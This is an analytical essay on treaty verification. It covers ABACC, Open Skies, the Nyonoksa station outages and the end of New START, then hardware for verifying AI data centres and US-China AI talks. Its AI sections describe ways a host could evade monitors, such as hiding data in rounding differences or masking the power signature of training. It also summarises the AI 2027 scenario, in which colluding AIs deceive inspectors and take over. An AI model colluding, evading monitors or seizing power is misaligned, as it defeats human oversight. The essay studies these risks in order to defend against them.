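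Arms Control Today reported that inspectors who arrived in April could not see many of the components. In *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Squassoni and Fite describe rumours that Brazil was hiding a design, perhaps German, that it had obtained secretly from abroad. Some observers estimated that the plant could make enough material for six bombs a year, which Brazil denied.

In October Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept other parts behind panels. Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the IAEA accepted an arrangement based on this access. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could cover the bearings in the first part of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later parts. The IAEA added cameras, seals and similar measures where uranium gas entered and left the centrifuges.

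Much like an information barrier, the compromise let inspectors check how the machines were connected and what went in and out without seeing how each machine worked. As with the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, agreeing on this access during the design might have avoided a public quarrel. The main dispute was between Brazil and the IAEA, so it does not show how ABACC would handle a serious accusation by Argentina.

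A harder case may come when Brazil fuels its planned nuclear submarine. The four-party agreement allows a country to take nuclear material out of the normal checks while the material powers a submarine, and does not entitle the IAEA to classified information about that use.

### Did the agency create trust or record it?

Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved long before 1991. In the 1970s the two countries were arguing over dams on the Paraná river, but *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* finds that their nuclear officials were already starting to cooperate. Their military governments settled the dispute in 1979. The next year a Brazilian president visited Argentina for the first time in more than four decades, according to the LSE. Both countries also wanted to protect their nuclear programmes from American pressure.

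Argentina later announced that it could enrich uranium, and in 1986 a Brazilian newspaper revealed deep shafts at an air force site at Cachimbo. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* credits Presidents José Sarney and Raúl Alfonsín with deciding to trust each other despite these crises. According to Americas Quarterly (2015), Alfonsín invited Sarney to Argentina's secret enrichment plant, and Sarney returned the invitation. NTI dates these visits to 1987 and 1988. Scientists and technicians then began visiting each other's sites more often.

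Historians disagree about how much rivalry Argentina and Brazil had to overcome. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that the two countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one. But Squassoni and Fite cite Sarney's 2005 confirmation that Brazil's military had once sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina. Neither country had nuclear weapons in 1991, so they had much less to hide from each other than the United States and Russia do.

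ABACC therefore mostly formalized trust that already existed. It has probably also helped preserve that trust, because each new government inherits a working system that would be awkward to dismantle. In August 2025 Argentina and Brazil jointly asked the United Nations to grant ABACC observer status, even though their presidents, Javier Milei and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, were on openly bad terms. Rivals whose relations have not already improved can copy ABACC's accounts and cross-inspections, but they should not expect the same goodwill when something goes wrong.

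The agency has also helped both countries deal with outsiders. Neither had accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared activities. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, accepted the four-party agreement as an alternative. Critics of a joint system may reasonably ask whether the partners are using it to avoid stricter checks by others.

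### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 depended on equipment that all its members could examine. It let its 34 members, including the United States and Russia, photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft, which gave countries without spy satellites their own pictures of a rival's forces. Members had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020.

Experts from any member state could inspect an aircraft and its cameras on the ground and attend test flights over marked targets. The tests established the lowest height at which the cameras would show no detail smaller than 30 centimetres. A camera that shows 30-centimetre details from 3,000 metres can show details of about 15 centimetres from 1,500 metres, so the minimum height protected secrets without anyone having to weaken the camera. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft again before each mission, send its own people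 on the flight, or insist on supplying its own aircraft. Both sides received the pictures, and every other member could buy copies.

The treaty's original rules were mainly for film cameras, so the members later agreed on rules for digital ones. In 2016 Russia asked to use digital cameras over the United States. Vincent Stewart, who led the US Defense Intelligence Agency, warned Congress that digital processing would help Russia collect valuable intelligence on bases, ports and other infrastructure. Supporters of the treaty replied that the 30-centimetre limit still applied and that commercial satellites offered similar pictures. But a computer can compare and enhance digital pictures much more easily than film, even at the same resolution, which supports Stewart's warning. In September 2018 the American delegation refused to approve the digital equipment on a new Russian aircraft, then approved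 it later that month.

The joint examination settled the technical question but not the disputes about where aircraft could fly. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and near its border with Georgia. In 2019 it also refused part of a flight over a military exercise. The United States cited such restrictions when it announced its withdrawal in May 2020, and accused Russia of using the pictures to plan attacks on infrastructure. The United States left the treaty that November.

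Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of its territory to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. The other members kept the treaty going without the two countries whose forces had mattered most. The United States also retired its two Open Skies aircraft in 2021, so a later government could not have resumed flights quickly.

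### Stations that went silent

In the test-ban monitoring network, which grew out of the seismic trials in Geneva, the host countries own and operate the stations.

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear specialists from Sarov, where VNIIEF had built the AVNG. American officials later said the explosion involved a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russian stations at Dubna and Kirov, which sample the air for radioactive particles, stopped sending data on 10 August, and two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. The operators of the Dubna and Kirov stations reported communication problems.

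If each station fell silent on one day in twenty for unrelated reasons, all four would be silent on a given day only once in

20⁴ = 160,000 days

This makes four separate breakdowns very unlikely, but one fault in a shared communications system could have the same effect. The timing is suspicious because particles from the accident might have revealed what had exploded, but it does not prove that anyone ordered the data stopped.

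Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said sending data was voluntary. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, and the accident was not a nuclear test. By 20 August, Bilibino and Zalesovo were working again and sending their stored data. Such data can fill a gap only if the instrument digitally signed them as it recorded them, with a key the host could not use to sign altered versions.

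Russia's silence could not hide the explosion. Three seismic stations and one that records low-frequency sound had detected it. In the following days, Norway found traces of radioactive iodine near the Russian border but could not establish where they came from. A network with many hosts and several types of sensor gives each host less reason to switch off its own stations, a protection that two rivals sharing a single instrument lack.

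### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. As Mayhew and colleagues describe, the two countries exchanged data on each missile, launcher and bomber from the time it came under the treaty until its owner destroyed or converted it, and inspectors checked a sample. The treaty took this approach from earlier ones. By 2023, inspectors had carried out 328 inspections under it.

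The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that sanctions and closed airspace prevented its own inspectors from reaching American sites. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and the United States was arming Ukraine. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, although Russia promised to respect its limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later stopped supplying its own data.

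New START lost most of its verification three years before it expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments signed no agreement, and after the treaty expired he called for a new treaty instead. Nothing had replaced New START by April 2026. Inspectors used to check how many warheads a missile carried, which satellites can't show.

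New START inspections stopped when one government would no longer admit the inspectors, and a better detector would not have prevented that. The pause in 2020 made it easier to refuse them. The two sides had agreed to the pause for a good reason, but they set no date for inspections to resume automatically.

### Settling an anomaly

After any breakdown, it is useful to ask whether a better instrument would have changed the outcome. At Resende it would have, because better casings could protect the bearings without blocking the view of the pipes. In August 2019, a station the host could not shut off unnoticed would have removed some of the doubt, but only a government could have explained the accident. Under New START and in the last years of Open Skies, the governments disagreed about access and each other's aims.

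Rivals can share the first two steps of verification in Caughley's account, monitoring and analysing the evidence, but each government will decide for itself whether the other has broken the agreement. The U.S. State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) defines a violation as something the United States itself has determined to be contrary to a state's obligations, and draws on intelligence as well as cooperative measures. A joint technical team can still establish whether an instrument was working, which leaves the governments less to argue about.

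The team should start work before either government publicly accuses the other, because leaders find it hard to back down once a dispute is public. Mayhew and colleagues draw this lesson from the end of the INF Treaty. But a state that is cheating can use private talks to stall, so the talks need a deadline. The partners could give the engineers two weeks to examine a fault and the commission another month to discuss it. After that, either government would be free to publish the technical findings.

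### Rules for leaving

A state that wants to leave should have to give notice and keep supplying data until it has left. Let T be the number of months it would need, once free of the limits, to gain a dangerous advantage. If its rival needs R months to respond, the notice period N should satisfy

N + T ≥ R

If T is four months and R is nine, five months' notice is enough. The Open Skies Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and both the United States and Russia gave it. But Russia's suspension of New START took effect within about a week, so a prudent state will also try to shorten R by planning its response in advance.

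The partners should agree on what will happen to the data before they collect any. Each can keep a signed copy of the agreed results, with the keys needed to show that nobody has changed them. A third copy could go to a neutral data centre. The partners also need to decide in advance whether either may show the results to an ally. Russia raised that question about Open Skies only after the United States had left.

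Each side can keep its reference copy of the instrument. The copy used in the host's building is harder to deal with, because the host will not let the monitor take away its data-processing module, and the monitor will not want the host to destroy any evidence of tampering. The two sides could test that copy together one last time, let the monitor examine the other modules, and then destroy the data-processing module in front of both teams.

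Making the whole system depend on one agreement is also risky. The four-party agreement with the IAEA lasts only as long as Argentina and Brazil remain in their own accounting agreement. But both have since joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so either would still have to accept IAEA inspections if it left the accounting agreement. New START had no second agreement to fall back on, and its limits, data exchanges and inspections all expired on the same day. Rivals could put data exchange and instrument upkeep in a separate agreement that continues for a year or two after the limits end.

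A state that fears being trapped, or losing control of its secrets, is likely to refuse to join a shared system if leaving is hard. Easy exits might make a commitment look weak, but no clause can stop a major power from leaving once it has decided to. The rules can at least make its departure visible and leave both sides able to start again. For that, each side needs to keep some trained inspectors and a working instrument, which takes little effort compared with spending another decade building one.

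## Building verification hardware for AI chips and data centres

Two rivals that agreed to limit AI today would have no proven verification equipment to share, because engineers are still designing and testing it. The equipment would have to monitor data centres, where thousands of specialised chips work together as a cluster. The same chips can train a model, by adjusting its billions of internal numbers (weights) until it performs well, or run a finished model to answer requests (inference). Counting the chips is therefore not enough to show which they are doing.

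### What an AI rule would need checked

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples of what a host might have to prove: that a cluster runs models but does not train them, that the model it runs has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Some tools would suit all three claims and others only one, so governments need to choose the rule before their engineers can finish the design.

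A host can show that its cluster has not trained a large model by accounting for its chips' time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did and the monitor checks the records. The host then has to show that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. Suppose 10,000 chips run for a 720-hour month, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the host can explain 96 per cent of them, 288,000 remain unexplained. At that rate, a banned training run that needs 2 million chip-hours would take about seven months. But ten such data centres pooling their unexplained hours would need only about three weeks, so the monitor has to watch small sites as well as large ones.

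Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second at four bytes each, the group sends out about one megabyte a second. To train one large model, many groups would have to keep sending each other corrections to its weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, which would take more than two days at ten megabytes a second. Training needs thousands of exchanges. Checking this limit requires no access to the host's code, but engineers keep finding ways to train with fewer or smaller exchanges, so the parties would have to review the limit regularly.

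### Checking one data centre, step by step

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that supports a stricter check, in which the host must be able to explain everything that enters or leaves the cluster. The gateway uses network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable.

1. Closing other exits. Inspectors make sure that every cable between the cluster and the outside world runs through the gateway.
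2. Cleaning the traffic. Data travel in packets, and the host could hide messages in their addressing fields. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that both states generate together. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the host could send a code through their timing.
3. Recording. The gateway computes a fingerprint of the contents and sends only the fingerprint to the monitor. The host keeps the data. (Papers on AI call the fingerprint a commitment, because the host can't change the data later without the monitor noticing.)
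4. Challenging. The monitor picks some fingerprints at random, and the host has to deliver the matching data to a closed facility.
5. Recomputing. Machines in that facility run the declared model on the recorded request and compare the result with the recorded answer. The monitor learns only whether they match.

If a share p of the records is false and the monitor checks k of them, it finds at least one false record with a probability of

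1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on the amount of traffic, so the closed facility can be far smaller than the data centre it checks.

Neither state has to trust a processor that the other built. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the host a copy of everything that goes to the monitor, so the host can confirm that only fingerprints leave. Other splitters let the monitor confirm that the host has not altered the fingerprints on the way. Rivals would have much less to develop together, because glass is much easier to examine than a chip.

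The gateway makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the cluster, but it can't detect the training itself. To see more, the monitor would need taps inside the cluster. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the connections between racks captures everything sent over them but misses traffic within a rack.

Rounding errors cause a more serious leak. Chips round off each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the next token. A recomputation therefore has to tolerate small differences, and the host can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues put the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is

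200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a stolen or secretly trained model of one terabyte would leave the building in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip runs at full capacity and the host controls every answer. A host that sent messages by faking hardware failures could send out only about a thousand bits a day.

The leak shrinks if the recomputation matches exactly. With the same hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests, many systems already repeat their results bit for bit. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released code that does this for a leading model even when the number of simultaneous requests changes, apparently with little loss of speed. The Western verification designs need such code.

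### Why nobody can inspect a finished AI chip

The gateway can use fairly simple parts, but the AI chips behind it are among the most complex objects anyone makes. Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that even a state with extensive resources probably cannot verify an advanced chip after manufacture without destroying it. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all from outside. A laboratory can photograph the top layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next, but this destroys the chip, and it is unclear whether the method would work on a whole advanced chip. Hobbyists could map the old 6502 processor only because it is so much simpler.

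There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding one chip clean is only weak evidence that the next one is. Inspecting a random sample still helps if a cheat has to alter many chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate that destroying one chip in a thousand for inspection would detect tampering 63 per cent of the time in a batch with 1,000 altered chips. The chance falls to one in a thousand if only one chip is altered, which may be enough for the cheat if that chip is placed to read a whole cluster's secret data.

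*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) follows up on this problem by reviewing the known ways to protect a chip at every stage from design to manufacture. It finds that none is sufficient alone. An attacker might hide a flaw in a block of circuitry the designer bought from another company, or change the chemical treatment of a few transistors.

### Ways around the problem

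Rivals could watch the chip being made, watch it from outside, or recheck its work somewhere that both of them control.

| Approach | What the rivals would share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI chips together | An advanced factory open to both | It exposes trade secrets |
| Devices outside the chip | Gateways and sensors made from simpler parts | Inspectors have to close every other exit |
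| Mutually verified data centre | A sealed site that rechecks samples of secret work | Nobody has shown how to secure it against a determined state |

Making chips together would give rivals the best evidence about the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie describe a factory with a representative of each bloc on site, random assignment of finished chips to outside testers, and equipment that would make a different design only with an international inspector's permission. But the leading designers and manufacturers, such as Nvidia and TSMC, owe part of their lead to secret methods, and their governments regard losing those secrets as a security risk. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral verifiers who could see the secrets without passing them on. Rivals may find it easier to open an older factory that makes simple monitoring chips, since it has few valuable secrets.

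Devices outside the chip do not need the latest technology. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them after several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to reach enough data centres. These devices can also leak data. For example, a meter that reads a chip's power use a thousand times a second may reveal data even when the chip encrypts its memory. As with the warhead detector, the host will want a barrier between the measurement and the monitor.

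The mutually verified data centre is where the sampled work gets recomputed. Harack and colleagues imagine it in a neutral country, with nothing entering or leaving unless both states agree. Each state might keep the right to wipe every memory in the building if it feared an attack. That would let either state halt verification at any time, and the neutral country could still seize the site by force. Several sites in different countries would reduce both risks. Construction could begin at once, but the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and Harack and colleagues regard the site's feasibility as a crux for the whole field.

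If an automated test at this site gives an unclear result, a human assessor might go in and read the secret material. The assessor would report yes or no, perhaps with a flag visible from outside, and then accept a long period of isolation and travel restrictions.

The recomputation also has to run on AI chips that nobody can inspect. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a design whose security doesn't depend on those chips. The chips do the heavy calculation in an isolated room, while small, simple devices compute the fingerprints, compare the results and control what leaves. Each state has to trust only its own devices. An altered chip might spoil a calculation, but it would have no way to send a secret out. The paper is a working draft for an agreement between rival states, and Cankaya published it partly so that specialists would find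 its mistakes.

### Who would design and make the parts

Aarne and Petrie examine this question for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A flexHEG is a rule-enforcing "guarantee processor" that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want to develop a similar processor openly.

Aarne and Petrie think states may be able to adapt existing software and processor logic designs, because reviewers can check afterwards that these are correct. Open projects would be better starting points than commercial products, whose makers hurry to market and defend against weaker attackers. The enclosure is harder because engineers have no equivalent of a mathematical proof that a box will resist drilling, freezing and X-rays. Aarne and Petrie therefore favour a new joint design for it, in which the partners justify every choice to each other.

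If the states can't work together that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. Neither state could fake an approval. However, either could stop the other's chips by changing its own processor's output, so the parties would need a rule for restarting them. Duplication is expected to be affordable, with security costs rising, for example, from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. The comparison circuit would still need an enclosure that both states trust, perhaps one state's box inside the other's.

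Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the other's AI chips. The maker would then want the enclosures to be as strong as possible, because its rival would be the one trying to break in. This does not work for the guarantee processor, since a hidden flaw in it might let the maker switch off its rival's computers.

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a public, open research programme to build verification hardware. They expect the hardware to have commercial uses, such as protecting a company's model from theft when it runs in someone else's data centre. Commercial demand could pay for development while governments have no treaty, but it would favour hardware designed to resist thieves over hardware designed to resist the state that owns the data centre.

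### Six layers of evidence

Because each kind of hardware has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Closest view of what the chip does | The monitor may distrust the supplier |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
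| Sensors, such as power meters | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved problems in interpreting the signals |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Nearly ready to use | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | A state can act alone | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The chip features already partly exist. Recent Nvidia chips have a mode called confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's operator and lets a remote user confirm which code is running. Nvidia did not intend the version on its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which a host state that owns the building would have plenty of time to carry out.

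The hardware layers are also less independent than the table suggests, because taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse what they record. A flaw in that cluster would weaken both layers at once. The three layers that depend on people do not share this weakness, and rivals can use them without developing anything together. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to circumvent the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress, so an early agreement would rely heavily on staff and spies.

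### How far the prototypes have got

Interest in verification grew quickly in 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss recomputation, sensors, confidential computing and related methods. In July, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

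Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers despite small rounding differences. The company also works on packet fingerprints, power analysis and ways to prove that a machine has wiped its memory. Its account of the pilot includes no test results.

The startup Lucid Computing has a plan that is closer to what rivals would need. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each and testing three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. A red team, meaning specialists who try to defeat the equipment, plans its attacks without showing them to Lucid in advance. The Russian-American AVNG demonstration had no red team. The parties also agree before testing on how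 to publish the results, including failures. Tests on sixteen chips can't reveal the problems of running a cluster of 100,000, but an attack that works on sixteen may well work on the larger system. Lucid also offers other researchers free space in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find (Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*).

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed exists only as a specification and a software simulation, and they have yet to test the assembled system. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000. Much faster equipment already does similar jobs in ordinary networks. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

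Researchers are trying to detect AI training from a data centre's electricity use. Training repeats the same step many times, with the chips calculating and then pausing to exchange results, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a host that secretly replaces some inference with training, while a monitor measures only the site's total power use. In the model, training, unlike inference, adds a peak at one frequency. A host that knew about the test could try to hide this peak by varying the length of its training steps or running pointless calculations during the pauses.

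*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) moves the sensor much closer to measure the current an H200 draws. Its recordings include inference, training, work unrelated to AI, and training episodes hidden inside declared inference. The hidden episodes matter most because a classifier that can separate honest examples may still miss a disguised one. Scher and Thiergart expected such classification to be difficult against a state, but easier if the monitor could briefly see the host's code and record what honest work looks like.

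Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and a more robust system for many sites would take one to three years of intense effort. The pilots are much smaller than either of these projects. Even a successful pilot would not settle whether China would accept the equipment, because Chinese engineers would want to attack it themselves.

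### The H20 and chips that report their location

A dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows how confidence can suffer when one side supplies the hardware. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, citing calls by American legislators for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors or remote off-switch. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, but Nvidia could not prove there was none, because nobody can inspect a finished chip that thoroughly.

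CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argued that export controls alone were hard to enforce because smugglers were already moving AI chips, and that security features in the chips could help. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location.

A server can use the speed of light to check roughly where a chip is. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives four milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. But someone who extracts the key can put it in another device near the server, then move the chip anywhere without the check detecting it.

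A chip can have a location check without an off-switch, but a buyer who can't inspect the chip must trust the seller that the off-switch isn't there. According to Harack and colleagues, when the United States considered helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, Pakistan similarly feared that the American technology might let Washington stop it from using them.

China also had commercial reasons to criticise the H20, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how much Beijing feared a backdoor, but it does suggest that a supplier cannot clear itself of suspicion once a government raises the question. Huawei would have the same difficulty if Americans were asked to rely on its chips.

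If both states designed a location check and it applied to both states' chips, it would at least not look like a tool of one side's export policy. Military users would still object, because an enemy could use exact locations to target the chips. Harack and colleagues suggest using less precise locations, or a register in which a state takes responsibility for a chip without saying where it is. They also propose data centres in containers, which a military could open to inspection and then move to an undisclosed place.

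### Why AI-enabled weapons are harder to check

Harack and colleagues judge that rules for data centres could become verifiable within five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons. Weapons are harder to verify because they move around and almost any detail of their design could help an enemy defeat them, whereas a data centre stays in one place and its owner can keep other secrets out of the building.

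Suppose a treaty forbids drones from firing without a human decision. The host could open a drone to show that the AI has no connection to the trigger, but the inspector would also see much of the drone's other hardware. Even then, a distant computer could send the firing signal in place of a person. The host might instead show that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy, but this only works for rules about what the drone is capable of.

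If the rule concerns the AI model, the monitor has to confirm that the drone carries the approved one. The host could replace that model with a software update as soon as the inspector leaves. A design that prevented updates would solve this, but armies update software often. The model would also need encryption that survives capture, since an enemy may recover the wreckage. The necessary hardware does not exist yet.

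Alternatively, each drone could record fingerprints of its data as it operates. The host could reveal the data to a neutral body months or years later, when the data is less sensitive. Late checks might deter some abuses, but they would do little to help a rival that fears losing the war in the meantime. A small drone may also have too little storage.

Joint development does not remove these obstacles, because the host mainly objects to letting anyone near the weapon. An information barrier might hide some of what an instrument measures, as it does for warheads. But a drone's software can change every week, unlike a warhead's plutonium, which stays the same for years.

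### Tools that AI writes or runs

If an AI's work comes with a machine-checked proof, the AI can help build verification tools without anyone having to trust it. Both states would have to trust a model that reads secret data and reports whether the host has complied, because neither can check its reasoning in the same way.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that such an AI inspector could examine complex properties that no simple test captures, such as whether a secret model would help someone build a weapon, and reveal only its verdict. Unlike a human assessor, it could be erased afterwards. They say this depends on favourable developments in AI technology. The host would want proof that the inspector was not also searching for secrets, and the monitor would worry that the host had learned how to mislead the inspector. Each state could run its own inspector and refer disagreements to people, but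 both models may miss the same problem.

They also consider building AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but possibly extremely difficult for more capable ones.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an extreme form of joint development. In both of its endings, American and Chinese AI systems design a treaty AI called Consensus-1.

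In the "race" ending, Consensus-1 replaces both countries' AI systems and is supposed to serve both countries. New factories make tamper-evident chips that can run only Consensus-1, and human inspectors from each country watch to make sure the other gains no secret advantage. But neither country's AI shares its makers' goals, and the two AIs have made their own deal. The inspectors find no cheating between the states, and Consensus-1 later kills almost everyone.

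In the "slowdown" ending, the Americans have an AI they can trust. The two governments reject a joint successor AI, partly because one side might secretly have shaped its values. They settle for a more limited Consensus-1 that only enforces the treaty, and each country keeps its own AI. Both replace their chips at the same pace so that neither can gain by stopping halfway. The treaty holds, but China's AI still does not share its makers' goals and eventually helps overthrow the Chinese government.

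The scenario exposes a gap in the usual case for joint development, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen. Having each side's engineers check the other's work guards against a rival government, but it offers no protection if both governments have handed the checking to AI systems that cooperate against them. The two governments would be safer if they let AI propose designs and search for flaws, but left final approval to people using tools simple enough for those people to check themselves.

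## Choosing a first joint project for the United States and China

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026 but have not agreed to verify each other's conduct. A joint project on verification equipment would therefore have to begin before any such agreement, and both governments have reasons to be wary of the project.

### What the two governments have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The last official talks had taken place in Geneva two years earlier. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls them a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

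The leaders met again in Washington in September. They agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments agree on these points but use different names for the talks. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

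VOA reported that the incident channel was still not working in mid-November and that the two governments relied on direct contact between senior officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use their next meeting to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced models.

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation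 should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how it will work.

None of these agreements includes verification. The one on military AI would also be among the hardest to verify. Inspectors would have to get close to weapons, and even a perfect record of an officer approving every strike might not show that the officer had made the decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

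### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Trump does not want to share while the United States is ahead. He told reporters after the September summit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On the first morning of talks, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). He announced joint guardrails two months later, which suggests that his position can change.

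His objection is strong against sharing models or chip designs, but weaker against sharing a device that records network traffic, because the American lead does not depend on such devices. The United States has also shared safety technology from a position of strength before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. (American officials later refused China similar help.) But a Chinese monitor inside a leading American data centre might well learn how large the lead is and where it comes from, so the partners should test their equipment somewhere else.

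Beijing suspects that limits on AI are meant to hold China back. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown and for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In response, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the talks for ChinaTalk, sees a parallel with nuclear weapons, where China seems to be building towards parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

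The leading country thus sees no reason to accept inspection, and the trailing country fears that any limit would keep it behind. A project that only tests equipment partly avoids both objections, because neither country has to slow down or admit inspectors to its best data centres.

China has its own reason to want checks. According to ThePrint, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that the Chinese side was concerned about whether Washington regulates the most advanced models enough. Some Chinese scholars have gone further and asked for joint work. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that cooperation should come before trust, contrary to the usual advice, and that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong complains that American institutions largely write the standards for judging whether American companies' models are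 dangerous, so Beijing can't separate the evaluation from those companies' interests. Washington, in turn, gets little reassurance from a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider has checked.

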